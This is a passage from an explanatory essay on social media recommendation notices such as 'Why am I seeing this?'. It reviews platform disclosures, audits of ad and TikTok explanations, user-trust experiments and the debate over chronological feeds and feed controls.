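It is unclear how much of this remains. *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (2025) lists explanations for posts and the Explore page on Instagram but none for reels, so the reels notice may never have reached everyone, or Meta may have dropped it. Meta's descriptions of the Facebook feed and the Instagram feed (*Instagram Feed AI system*), both updated in June 2026, list many ways to customise them, including snoozing a friend on Facebook and muting an account on Instagram, but neither mentions the notice. This is only weak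 evidence that the notices have gone, because the lists are about controls, but a user who relied on these descriptions would not learn that the notices had ever existed.

TikTok announced its version in *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (December 2022). The user opens the share panel on a video and taps a question mark labelled "Why this video". There are four kinds of reasons: the user's activity, such as watching, liking, commenting or searching; accounts they follow or that TikTok suggests to them; recent posts from their region; and popular posts from their region. The announcement describes no controls inside the panel.

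There is less to report about LinkedIn and YouTube. LinkedIn adds "Suggested Posts" to the feed based on a member's interests, according to Social Media Today's *LinkedIn adds algorithmically suggested posts to boost engagement*. Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring social media users’ experiences with algorithmic transparency cues*, report that LinkedIn and Instagram have begun to show why they recommend certain posts. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Behind the Feed*, found at least one element about recommendations in YouTube's app, but they pool their counts across platforms, so the counts do not show whether YouTube explains why it recommends individual videos.

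In the 2025 comparison, X explained ads but not posts or recommended accounts. In August 2026, Social Media Today reported, X began testing a tool that shows people any labels on their own posts or accounts that might limit their reach. The tool is useful to authors who suspect visibility filtering, but it doesn't tell readers why a stranger's post is in their feed.

### Finding a notice and checking it

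Guo and Wei's study is the broadest comparison of what the apps display. They counted "transparency cues", meaning any part of the interface that discloses or explains a platform's decision about ranking, advertising or content moderation, or lets the user act on it. This category is much wider than post notices because it also includes labels on ads, settings pages and help pages that a user can reach from a post.

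The researchers examined the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn, taking screenshots and recording every step needed to reach each cue. They collected 210 cues of 74 types. For each cue, they coded how the app displays it, what claim it contains and what the user can do in response.

| Subject of the cue | Cues found | Visible beside the post or ad | Links to a history, log or public archive | Offers a way to contest the decision |
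|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and ranking | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Content moderation | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |

More than half of the cues concerned ranking, but few of those were visible without searching for them. Across all subjects, it typically took two actions to reach a cue in a menu, four to reach one in the settings, and five to reach one in the documentation. Guo and Wei call this "compliance by displacement", meaning that the platform can point to an explanation that few people will reach. The number of actions required doesn't reveal a platform's motive, though. Phone screens are small, and some of the Facebook users Haque and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations only on request, which a menu provides.

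The 7% figure is harder to excuse. When a ranking cue gives a reason, users almost never get a record to check it against, such as the list of likes it refers to. Advertising does better partly because platforms already maintain public archives of ads. Controls have a related weakness, since only 9% of all cues stated how long a choice would last or how much it would cover. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* explains that tapping "Not interested" stops suggestions from that author and pushes similar posts down, but it is a documentation page, and pages of that type took five actions to reach.

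These percentages describe the screens the researchers captured. Apps differ by country, device, account and test group, and Guo and Wei warn against reading the counts as stable rates. They report no measure of how often independent coders agreed, and they did not examine whether the explanations were true.

Oeldorf-Hirsch and colleagues asked 515 adult social media users in the United States which cues appeared in their own feeds, and analysed the screenshots and descriptions they sent in. Most of the cues referred to the user's own behaviour ("you liked"), the behaviour of people in her network ("your friend commented"), or sponsorship. A user could not learn from any of these three types that the platform expected her to reply or to stay in the app longer.

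In open-ended answers, participants criticized algorithms and called for more transparency, though the survey had already raised the subject. The study also doesn't show how many people notice cues in ordinary use, because participants were looking for cues to screenshot for the researchers.

### A true sentence that gives the wrong reason

A faithful explanation names the factors that decided the ranking. A notice can accurately describe the user's past activity and still fall short of this if it leaves out the platform's prediction.

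In the earlier example, suppose a stranger writes a post blaming the road closure on cyclists. The user has twice liked posts about local traffic, and the notice on the stranger's post reads "You liked similar posts." The weights are still 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a tap on "not interested".

| Action | Stranger's post: probability | Stranger's post: contribution | Neighbour's post: probability | Neighbour's post: contribution |
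|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| "Not interested" | 0.003 | −0.15 | 0.001 | −0.05 |
| **Score** | | **0.39** | | **0.30** |

The stranger's post ranks first only because the model predicts that the user is likely to reply, and her reply will probably be angry. Compared with her neighbour's post, she is less likely to like this one and three times as likely to tap "not interested".

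The notice is literally true, since she did like two posts about traffic. But most readers would take it to mean that the platform expects her to like this one too, and the neighbour's post scores higher on that prediction.

Whether the notice is faithful depends on how the two likes affected the ranking. Prediction models can use the same past action for several predictions, so likes on traffic posts may raise the predicted chance of a reply. If this chance would have been 0.03 without the likes, and everything else had stayed the same, the stranger's post would have scored 0.19 and ranked below the neighbour's. In that case the notice gives a real cause but is incomplete, because it omits the predicted reply through which the likes affected the score. If, without the likes, the chance of a reply would still have been 0.05 and the chance of a like no higher than 0.04, the likes made no difference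 to the order, and the notice is unfaithful even though what it says is true.

A fair notice in the first case would be "We expect you to reply, partly because you liked posts about traffic," which is hardly longer than the original.

Under this formula, the notice should not mention anger, because the model predicts replies of any kind and a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one. "We expected you to be angry" would describe a prediction the platform never made. But if the platform also predicts the tone of replies, or if its staff have measured that replies to such posts are mostly hostile, it knows what sort of reaction it is promoting. A notice that mentioned only "a reply" would then leave out what the user would most want to know.

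### Audits of the reasons given

Outsiders can't see the scores, so audits have to check notices against something else. The earliest audits covered ads. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) examined the page where Google listed the interests it had inferred about each person. Full transparency was too hard to test, so the researchers defined opacity instead. They considered the page opaque if some browsing activity significantly changed the ads a person saw but changed nothing on the page.

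The same test would work on a feed. A researcher could run two automated accounts that behave identically, except that one lingers on boxing videos. If that account's feed fills up with boxing and no notice mentions viewing time, the notices are leaving something out. Passing the test would prove much less, because the notices could mention viewing time and still give it as the reason for the wrong videos.

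Researchers can check the explanations for ads more directly, by buying ads themselves. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues used a browser extension to collect 26,173 ads and their explanations from 35 Facebook users. They then bought ads aimed at those same users, so they knew which attributes they had targeted. Facebook's explanation showed at most one attribute, however many they had chosen. Facebook sometimes suggested that the advertiser "may" have selected an attribute that the researchers had not used.

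Facebook's rule for picking the one attribute shown in a notice made the omission of the others worse. Facebook chose based on the type of attribute and how many users had it, favoring common attributes over rare ones. An advertiser who targeted people by a sensitive attribute could therefore add a very common one, and the notice would show only the common one. Facebook's separate page of inferred interests also left out everything Facebook had obtained from data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information.

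Ad targeting has changed since then. Meta now offers tools that find an audience automatically, so advertisers need not specify whom they want to reach. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) collected ads and explanations from 201 Facebook users in early 2024. Most explanations for plainly local ads did not mention specifically local targeting. The researchers suspect that the automated tools are the cause, since a notice built to display an advertiser's choices has little to display when the advertiser makes none. They did not test this by comparing ads with and without those tools. No advertiser chooses who sees ordinary posts, so any explanation for those must come from the platform's own models.

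The best evidence on explanations for posts comes from a study of TikTok. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) ran automated accounts whose actions they fully controlled, and compared TikTok's explanations with what the accounts had done. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account, even though that account had never posted a comment.

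This is a plain factual error, unless TikTok counts something other than posting a comment as commenting. The audit also found that TikTok always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country. Such a reason may well be accurate. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research that found only about 30% to 50% of TikTok videos were personalised to the user's interests and interactions, so popularity could be the main reason users saw many of the others. But if TikTok gives the same reason for every video, users can't tell which videos it explains.

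TikTok may have since corrected the comment error. Mosnar and colleagues reran older experiments on TikTok's personalisation in early 2025 and got markedly different results, with viewing time now the strongest influence on what the accounts saw. They concluded that findings from a single audit often hold only for a short time. Their rerun did not cover the notices, so the 34% may hold only for the time of the original audit.

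Tests with the automated accounts can show that a stated action never happened. If the action did happen, they cannot show whether it was the reason for the recommendation, so the notice about cyclists would have passed.

### The argument from complexity

Platforms' general defence of vague notices is that the ranking is learned from thousands of signals, so any short explanation would be inaccurate and mislead readers. Parts of this argument appear in various company statements.

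Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called the process "pretty difficult to explain to the layperson" in Platformer's *Meta's Nick Clegg on how AI is reshaping the feed*. The 2022 paper *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* quotes a stronger view, that even the people who train these systems cannot fully explain them.

Each of the 22 system cards that Meta published in 2023 describes one system, its ranking steps, the controls users have and some of the main prediction models. In *Introducing 22 system cards that explain how AI powers experiences on Facebook* (2023), Meta says the cards cover only the ten most important models because it had learned that too much technical detail can make a system harder to understand. This reasoning supports choosing what to tell people, and it assumes that a short explanation can be accurate enough to be worth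 reading.

Ranking does use thousands of signals, but a few of them can still account for most of one result. Meta drew up its list of ten using internal tools that measure how much each model affects a system. Some of the entries are easy to put into words. According to the current description of Instagram's feed, Meta predicts how likely the first post is to keep a person in the feed for the rest of the session. "We put this first because we think it will keep you scrolling" is short, and it would be accurate where that prediction decided the order. Meta's announcements of its notices include nothing like it, and complexity can't be the reason, although embarrassment might be.

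A short statement can accurately explain why a user saw a particular post, just as a mechanic can correctly tell a driver that the car stopped because it ran out of petrol without describing how an engine works. The premise that no short statement is accurate holds only for general explanations, since no sentence can describe how Facebook would rank every post for every user.

The most promising form for these notices is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change that would have produced a different result, such as "Without this like, the post would not have appeared." To produce one, the platform would save the data it used to rank the feed, remove the like, rerun the ranking with the same models and check where the post ended up. It would not need to interpret the models' parameters. It could also rerun the ranking only when a user taps the notice, instead of for every post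 in every feed.

Counterfactuals are difficult to work out when a ranking depends on several actions together. In the cyclist example, suppose deleting either of the two likes lowers the reply probability only to 0.045. The post still scores 0.34 and stays on top. Tested one at a time, neither like seems to matter, though deleting both puts the neighbour first. The platform would have to test combinations of actions, and a user with years of activity has far too many combinations to test them all.

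Several counterfactuals are usually true of the same post. It might also have dropped if the user had spent less time on a traffic video last week, or if the neighbour had posted an hour later. Someone has to choose which one to show, and a platform could always choose the most flattering. The rerun is also only an approximation, because the deleted like helped train the models and influenced which posts the user saw afterwards, and so what else she did.

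*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) uses a small set of easily understood features to model how feeds are personalised, and argues that this could generate detailed explanations for users. It shows that short reasons can be specific. But a researcher's model can match TikTok's recommendations while relying on different factors, so the reasons it gives might be plausible without being TikTok's actual reasons.

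A short, incomplete explanation misleads only if readers draw a false conclusion from it. "The main reason is that we expect you to reply" omits a lot, but it misleads nobody if it is true. Facebook's ad explanations misled people because of how Facebook chose the single attribute to display, and it could have shown a more important one in the same space. The error in TikTok's comment notice had nothing to do with length or complexity, since checking whether an account has posted comments requires no understanding of machine learning. If short explanations always misled users, platforms would also struggle to defend the ones they already provide.

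A platform can report that it predicted a reply, but it often can't explain why the model set the chance at 0.05 rather than 0.03. Some of the signals are embeddings that people can't read, and much of a prediction may reflect the user's general habits. The more a platform relies on embeddings, the less a notice can explain. Meta adds that its models and signals change frequently, so a reason that was right for one post may not apply to a similar post a few days later.

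A platform could say in its notice, "We expected you to reply, but we can't tell which of your past actions led to that." This would disappoint a user who wanted to know what she had done to get the cyclist post, but it would be more accurate than "You liked similar posts" if her likes made no difference.

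## What explanations change in users' understanding and trust

Whether a notice succeeds depends on which effect researchers measure, because a user may be pleased by an inaccurate notice and disappointed by an accurate one. Suppose she opens the notice on the stranger's post about cyclists and reads, "We expect you to reply." She may learn that the app ranks her feed at all (awareness) and that expected replies push a post up (correct understanding). That understanding might help her judge whether the ranking is biased towards quarrels, or make her feel that she has some control over it. She might also trust the app more or less, or change what she does, for example by no longer answering strangers.

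An explanation can make users feel more in control while leaving them with a worse understanding of the ranking. For example, if a user who keeps seeing quarrels about traffic is told "You liked similar posts", she might feel in control and stop liking posts about traffic. If her likes did not affect the order, she would now understand the ranking less well than before, and the quarrels would keep appearing.

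People who design recommendation systems have long distinguished between the goals an explanation can serve. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a widely cited framework by Tintarev and Masthoff with seven separate goals, including transparency, trust, persuasiveness and scrutability (users' ability to correct what the system assumes about them). A company that reports good results from its explanations may have tested only one of the seven.

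### Awareness and judgement

In *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) ran an online experiment on how different explanations of Facebook's News Feed affected people's beliefs and judgements about it. According to a reader's notes on jzhao.xyz, they distinguish "how" explanations, which cover the system's reasoning and the data it uses, from "why" explanations, which give the motives for having the system but leave out how it works. For the feed in the example, a "how" explanation would mention the predictions and the weighted sum. A "why" explanation would give a reason such as that nobody has time to read every post.

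All the explanations made participants more aware of how the feed works. They also helped them decide whether the feed was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less helpful for judging whether the feed's output was correct, or how sensible and consistent its behaviour was.

This pattern makes sense because judging the output takes information that a general explanation does not contain. A user who knows that a reply counts ten times as much as a like still can't tell whether the feed was right to put a stranger's post above her neighbour's. She would need to see the posts that the feed ranked lower or left out, and to have a view of what the feed is for. The Facebook users whom Eslami and colleagues interviewed in 2015 could see such posts by comparing the feed with everything their friends had posted, and they easily found friends whom Facebook had put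 in the wrong group.

The effect on perceived bias is harder to interpret. Rader and colleagues studied people's beliefs and judgements, but could not look inside Facebook's ranking to check whether they were correct. Someone can become surer that a feed is biased, or that it is fair, and be wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a short text can make people aware of the ranking, but weaker evidence that it helps them judge the ranking more accurately.

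In a newer experiment, reported in *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) showed 120 participants short invented scenarios based on explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants rated them for clarity, understandability, trust, satisfaction and scepticism, and for whether they could act on them. People who understood algorithms better gave more favourable ratings, and this mattered more than the platform or style of explanation.

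Knowledgeable readers may be able to fill in what a notice omits. Someone who knows that TikTok predicts many actions can read "You commented on similar videos" as one input among several. But people who feel confident about technology may also simply rate notices higher. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because researchers can't randomly assign long familiarity with algorithms.

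Alam and colleagues conclude that better interface design can't solve the problem alone and that users need more algorithmic literacy. Their result is at least as consistent with platforms writing notices for the people who need them least. *A User-Centric Review and Comparative Analysis of Explainable AI Methods* (Solaiman, 2026) similarly criticises platforms for giving everyone the same kind of explanation. The big platforms' notices also resemble one another, and most are short lists of past actions and general factors. Small differences between them don't rule out that a very different notice, such as one naming the predicted reply, would help people with little technical knowledge.

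Participants were generally satisfied with the explanations, yet many doubted that platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. The researchers call this paradoxical, but a person can find a notice clear and pleasant to read and still suspect that it leaves out the main reason. The audits of Facebook's ads and TikTok's videos suggest that this suspicion would often be right. If the researchers had asked only about satisfaction, the notices would have looked like a success. Participants also had no way to check a vignette against their own activity, so their ratings could not reflect whether a notice was accurate.

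### How much to explain

Most of the argument that an explanation can contain too much goes back to an experiment on course grades in *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016). A real incident in a large university class inspired the experiment. Students found out that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, then became upset again when he announced the original and corrected grades side by side.

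Kizilcec recreated this with 103 learners in an online course on Coursera. Each had written an essay, graded it themselves and had it graded by other students. An algorithm adjusted the result for graders who were harsh, lenient or unreliable. Kizilcec then randomly gave learners one of three messages with their grade. In the first group, 39 learners read only that the grade came from their peers. Another 34 also read that a statistical procedure had corrected for the graders' bias and accuracy. The other 30 read all of this and also saw each raw grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

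On the same page, learners rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade them fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted learners as disappointed if their grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

| Message with the grade | Trust among disappointed learners | Trust among the others |
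|---|---|---|
| Source of the grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Plus the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Plus raw and adjusted grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among learners who saw the shortest message, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the rest. Explaining the procedure removed this difference, but showing the raw grades brought it back. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for a middle amount of transparency.

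The evidence in the table is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The gap closed partly because trust among the other learners was lower with the second message (3.70 against 4.18), although with so few people that may be chance. Across all 103 learners, the amount of explanation had no significant effect on trust. The conclusion depends on the difference in effect between disappointed and satisfied learners. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but it came from groups of fewer than 40 people that Kizilcec then divided again.

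Kizilcec offers two reasons why more detail might lower trust. The numbers may have confused learners, who reported understanding the system less well when they saw the raw grades than when they read only about the procedure. Or the numbers may have drawn attention away from a fair procedure and back to a disappointing grade. He did not interview the learners, so he couldn't find out which. His trust score also includes a question about understanding, so confusion lowers the score by definition.

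A third possibility is that the raw grades gave people better grounds for doubt. A learner who sees that her peers disagreed widely about her essay has learned something true about peer grading. The middle message described "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few people could have checked but which may have reassured them because it sounded rigorous.

The main finding that carries over to feeds is that explanations made a difference to people who had not got what they expected. The Facebook users whom Haque and colleagues interviewed likewise wanted explanations mostly for unfamiliar posts. A platform could therefore show a notice beside a post that is unlike anything the user usually sees and keep the other notices in a menu. For the same reason, a trial that averages over all users and posts could find no effect on trust even if the notices mattered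 a lot in the few cases where people wondered why they were seeing a post.

This reassurance may not carry over to social media feeds. Kizilcec's middle message described a correction for unfairness, and he suspects that learners needed to hear this to react well. An honest account of a feed that ranks by engagement would describe predictions of likes, replies and viewing time, which need not sound fair. The woman in Elkhart was furious once she understood that Facebook gave her more of whatever she clicked on.

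Kizilcec's experiment on grades also doesn't establish how long a notice about feed ranking should be. A grade is a single number that learners can compare with their own estimate, with a certificate at stake, whereas a feed orders hundreds of posts and users don't predict that order beforehand. The results give some support to platforms that cite the danger of too much detail as a reason to keep the first message short. But they don't justify refusing more detail to people who ask, since Kizilcec thinks the option to find out more could build trust.

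### What people do after reading an explanation

Researchers have long judged explanations of recommendations by how persuasive they are. In an experiment from 2000, described in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), Herlocker and colleagues showed people 21 kinds of explanation for a film recommendation and asked how likely they were to see the film. Explanations based on the ratings of similar users did best, and statistical ones did worst. The experiment did not check whether participants later saw the film. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* also reports that AI models asked to rate six of these explanations ordered them much as people had, with a correlation of up to 0.90. If that holds elsewhere, a company could tune its explanations for persuasiveness without asking users.

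The wording of an explanation can change whether people follow a recommendation, even when the item is the same. According to the American Marketing Association's *The Science Behind Recommended for You* (2019), mentioning the other people who liked an item backfires when those people seem different from the customer, for example in age or gender.

Recent tests on live services measure behaviour directly. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week test at Netflix that compared explanations with no explanations among tens of millions of mobile app users. With explanations, viewing shifted towards titles that users had not watched before, and more browsing sessions ended with a user playing a title.

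The Netflix explanations link a recommended title to one the user has watched, for instance by calling it a heartfelt holiday romance like the earlier film. A language model writes them for each title, other models check that they are accurate and inoffensive, and a further model picks the one that best suits each user, so many people can see the same text. This process does not record why the ranking showed the title to a particular person, and a faithful explanation would have to give that reason. The explanations may be true and useful as descriptions of films, but the change in viewing does not show whether anyone understood the recommendations better.

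A second live test found a large increase in clicks, but its design makes the cause unclear. *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration* (2026) describes an eight-week test in July and August 2025 that showed customers recommendations with written reasons. Customers clicked on these 1.48 times as often as on recommendations chosen by human staff without reasons, and 1.61 times as often as on those from an older machine-learning system. However, the new model chose the items as well as writing the reasons, and in offline tests it chose better when it wrote a reason first. Customers may have clicked more because the recommendations were better, and might have done so even without seeing the reasons.

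Even a clear change in behaviour is poor evidence of understanding. Eslami and Karahalios (2017) point out in *Investigating Users’ Understanding of Invisible Algorithms and Designing around It* that people's beliefs about an algorithm can change what they do whether or not those beliefs are correct.

An intervention can also increase the behaviour it was meant to reduce. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a field experiment on a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. Luo argues that the campaign revealed strong demand for the content it promoted, and that the recommendation system learned from the response and served more of it.

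A notice that explains a ranking could set off a feedback loop. If "You liked posts about traffic" prompts a user to open more posts about traffic, the models will train on those clicks and the statement will become more accurate. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, warn that isolated transparency measures can have considerable side effects, including feedback loops. A survey taken right after people read the notice would miss such effects.

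None of these tests randomly assigned explanations of posts in a social media feed. Outsiders could run such a test without a big platform's permission. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes how researchers can modify a feed or app on an open social network and randomly assign warning labels to users or posts, while people keep using their real accounts. Researchers could use the same set-up to give some users an accurate explanation, others a vague one and the rest none, then track whom they mute, what they reply to and whether they stay. But the results would come from the researchers' own feed, and people might react differently to Facebook's explanations of its feed.

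### Whether trust is the right goal

Kizilcec defines trust as a confident expectation that nobody will exploit one's vulnerabilities. By that definition, more trust benefits users only if the platform does not exploit their vulnerabilities. An explanation that makes people comfortable with a feed full of quarrels would raise trust scores in a survey but leave them worse off than if they had stayed suspicious.

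Still, an explanation that increases trust in a ranking benefits everyone if the ranking deserves it. The grading algorithm in Kizilcec's course belonged to a type that had made peer grades 30% more accurate in earlier research, so a learner who rejected it would have been rejecting a fairer grade. Similarly, a social media user who wrongly thinks that her friends are ignoring her, or that a platform is suppressing her views, may be unhappy or leave.

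People can work out whether to trust a recommender when they can check its results. In an experiment in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), participants listened to songs accompanied by cues from systems that were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. Their trust followed each system's accuracy within the first ten songs. The more they trusted a system, the more its "dislike" cues lowered their ratings of the songs.

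Social media users can easily tell whether a post interests them, but they can't check what the feed left out or whether it makes their neighbours angrier with one another. Their trust may therefore depend on the part of the ranking they can see, although explanations matter most for the rest.

Explanations may reassure some people who never read them. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* mentions findings that users feel transparency and trust merely because they know explanations are available. An explanation in a menu that hardly anyone opens could therefore raise trust while informing few people, and a platform that measured only trust would have no reason to make its explanations easier to find or to correct mistakes in them.

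Rader and colleagues have a better aim, which the notes on jzhao.xyz give as "appropriate reliance, rather than blind faith". To test for it, researchers would need truthful explanations of two feeds, one that serves its users well and one that doesn't. Suppose people who see no explanations rate their trust in each feed at 3 on Kizilcec's scale. If explanations raise both scores to 4, average trust rises, but users are no better at telling the feeds apart. If the good feed rises to 4 and the bad one falls to 2, average trust stays at 3, but the explanations have helped users distinguish them. The researchers would have to decide which feed is the good one, perhaps by asking people a week later which posts they were glad to have seen.

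A single trust score also doesn't show what people trust. Data & Society's *Trust Issues* (2025) treats trust as a relationship and a process that people contest and transfer from one object to another, instead of a quantity that rises and falls. A user can trust her neighbour's account of a road closure, doubt the order in which Facebook showed it to her, and have no opinion of Meta. An explanation of the ranking should affect her doubt about the order.

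### Seeing a system and contesting it

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, dispute the more basic assumption that people who can see into a system can understand and govern it. They describe ten limits of transparency as an ideal. One is that exposure changes nothing if a company is powerful enough to withstand the embarrassment. Another is that disclosure leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information, as if everyone had the time and skill. Companies can also bury important facts under unimportant ones, and a system that keeps learning will soon differ from any description of it. Ananny and Crawford found little good evidence that transparency builds trust.

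Their deeper objection is that an algorithmic system contains no single thing to inspect, and they want critics to examine the whole system. It consists of code, data and the people who build it, use it and respond to one another through it. For example, the effect of ranking weights on a feed depends on what people post and how others respond.

They add that people learn about complex systems more by interacting with them than by looking inside them. *Bonsai* (2025) applies this idea in a system that lets users build their own feeds, on the theory that people understand a ranking they have written themselves. Building a feed does little to help users understand what Instagram is doing with their posts.

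Defenders of disclosure can reply that people don't need to understand a whole system to contest one of its decisions. A TikTok user who has never commented on anything can tell that the notice "You commented on similar videos" is wrong without understanding machine learning. For *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people without technical backgrounds about explanations in search engines. The participants found Google's explanations too obvious to be very useful, but they liked being able to contest the results.

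Explanations help users dispute some decisions more than others. If a filter hides a creator's post, a stated reason tells her which rule she needs to show the post didn't break. A viewer who reads "We expect you to reply" has less to dispute. She can say that she won't reply, or that she doesn't want to see posts chosen on that basis, but the second objection is to the goal of the ranking, and correcting her data won't resolve it.

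To contest anything, a user also needs somewhere to send the complaint and someone who has to answer it. The ranking cues that Guo and Wei counted hardly ever offered either. This supports Ananny and Crawford's argument, since on most of these apps a user who spots a false reason can only close the notice.

But the two positions are closer than they look. Ananny and Crawford accept that holding a system accountable may require access to its code, and they offer their ten limits as starting points for better forms of accountability. Partial disclosure can also help people other than the user who reads it. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou could show that TikTok was giving false reasons because TikTok displayed them on screen, where automated accounts could collect thousands. A single user who was wrongly told that she had commented might have assumed she had forgotten doing so.

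## Whether users want explanation or control

Some people who ask why a post is in their feed mainly want it gone. The woman who said she would do whatever Facebook told her if that let her see her cousin's story also wanted a result, and an explanation would only have been a way to get it.

A user may want to know why a post appeared, change what appears, or leave the ranked feed. Apps have a separate feature for each. A "Why am I seeing this?" notice gives a reason for the post but doesn't change the feed. Users can change it by tapping "Not interested", though this doesn't tell them why the post appeared. A feed that shows only followed accounts, newest post first, removes the ranking and most of what needed explaining.

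### A reason without a slider, and a slider without a reason

Suppose an app explains its ranking perfectly but has no settings. The user opens the notice on the stranger's post about cyclists and learns that it came first because the app predicted she would reply. She could still influence the feed by no longer replying to strangers, since the app adjusts to her behavior, but she would have to give up those conversations to do it.

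Some people already feel this burden. One of the 15 Bluesky users who tried the feed-building system *Bonsai* explained that a like or a reply often isn't a request for more of the same, and was relieved that Bonsai ignored such actions. Another complained that lingering on one post could reshape a whole feed, even if the post hadn't been very interesting.

Suppose a second app has a working slider marked "arguments" but doesn't explain it. The user turns it down and the quarrel about cyclists disappears, which may be all she wanted. Two weeks later, she notices that she hasn't seen her neighbour's posts lately. The app may count the neighbour's questions about road closures as arguments, or the neighbour may have gone on holiday. Moving the slider back would be a poor test because the available posts will have changed.

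The second app would probably please more people. But it can't tell them why they see one person's posts and not another's.

### Leaving the ranked feed

A newest-first feed needs very little explanation. "You follow this page and it posted ten minutes ago" fully and accurately explains why a post appears, and the user can check it against the clock.

More Americans approve of chronological feeds than of algorithmic ones. In March 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens to rate possible features of social media platforms from "very good" to "very bad". Of the respondents, 76% thought showing posts in chronological order was a good idea, compared with 48% for ordering them by algorithm and 35% for having people curate them. The margin of error is about four percentage points, far too small to account for the gap between chronological and algorithmic ordering.

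But respondents rated each option separately, so they never had to choose. The approval figures for chronological and algorithmic ordering add up to 124%, so at least 24% must have approved of both. In the same poll, 66% approved of personalised recommendations and 78% wanted a section for discovering new content. Many people apparently want a plain feed of accounts they follow, with recommendations nearby. YouGov didn't ask whether a good explanation would have made the algorithmic feed more acceptable, and respondents rated the idea of each feed without first using it for a week.

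How people use a chronological feed is harder to interpret. Twitter kept one group of users on one for comparison, and by November 2021 that group was seeing about 38% fewer posts per day than other users, according to figures collected in *Bonsai*. When Meta tried feeds ordered largely by time in 2020, people spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

Platforms can reasonably take this as evidence that ranking makes their apps more engaging, but it is weaker evidence that users prefer ranking. The people in these experiments did not choose their feed. Someone who closes the app sooner may be bored or may have finished reading what her friends posted, and a company that sells advertising loses money in both cases.

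The 2020 experiments also measured what people saw. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that the chronological feeds on both platforms contained more political and more untrustworthy content than the ranked ones, though Facebook's contained less uncivil content. Switching to a chronological feed had no significant effect on political polarisation over three months. At least in an election season, users who want a cleaner feed won't necessarily get one by sorting posts newest first.

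DiResta and Kramer also point out that people have trouble discovering anyone outside their own network, and that whoever posts most often takes up most of the space. If the comedy page posts 12 times a day and the neighbour posts once, the user will scroll past a dozen jokes for each item of local news. Knowing exactly why this happens won't make the feed any better for her.

A redesigned ranking can also improve on the usual one without users having to adjust any settings. William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 Republicans and Democrats on Bluesky for two months around the US election of November 2024, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. They assigned each person a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed, or a feed they had designed to represent a wider range of posts. They concluded that redesigning the ranking can reduce toxic and divisive content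 and make the feed more enjoyable.

EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling, and in 2026 Australia proposed a right to a feed showing only accounts the user follows. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected to the Australian proposal. A different argument, from RMIT University in Melbourne, was that a choice of feeds means little without transparency.

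The RMIT argument is strongest when a user is choosing between feeds. She can try both, but neither shows her what it left out. The participants in Illinois learned what was missing only when researchers showed them the full and filtered feeds side by side. A platform could offer the same comparison beside the button that switches feeds. Once the user has switched, she needs much less explanation because she can state the new feed's rule herself. The right to switch therefore has some value even on a platform that explains nothing, although it does little for people who want to keep recommendations but see fewer quarrels.

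### What people click and what they say they want

The main argument for giving users controls is that their behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. In 2022 Facebook introduced buttons for asking to see more or less of a kind of post, which Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) now calls "Interested" and "Not interested". Meta reported at the time that its engineers had seen some people like a post and then ask for less of the same, so a ranking formula that counts likes would show these people posts they don't want.

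Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared what 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 engaged with and what they said they wanted to see. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but they had not engaged more with reliable sources in the mock feed.

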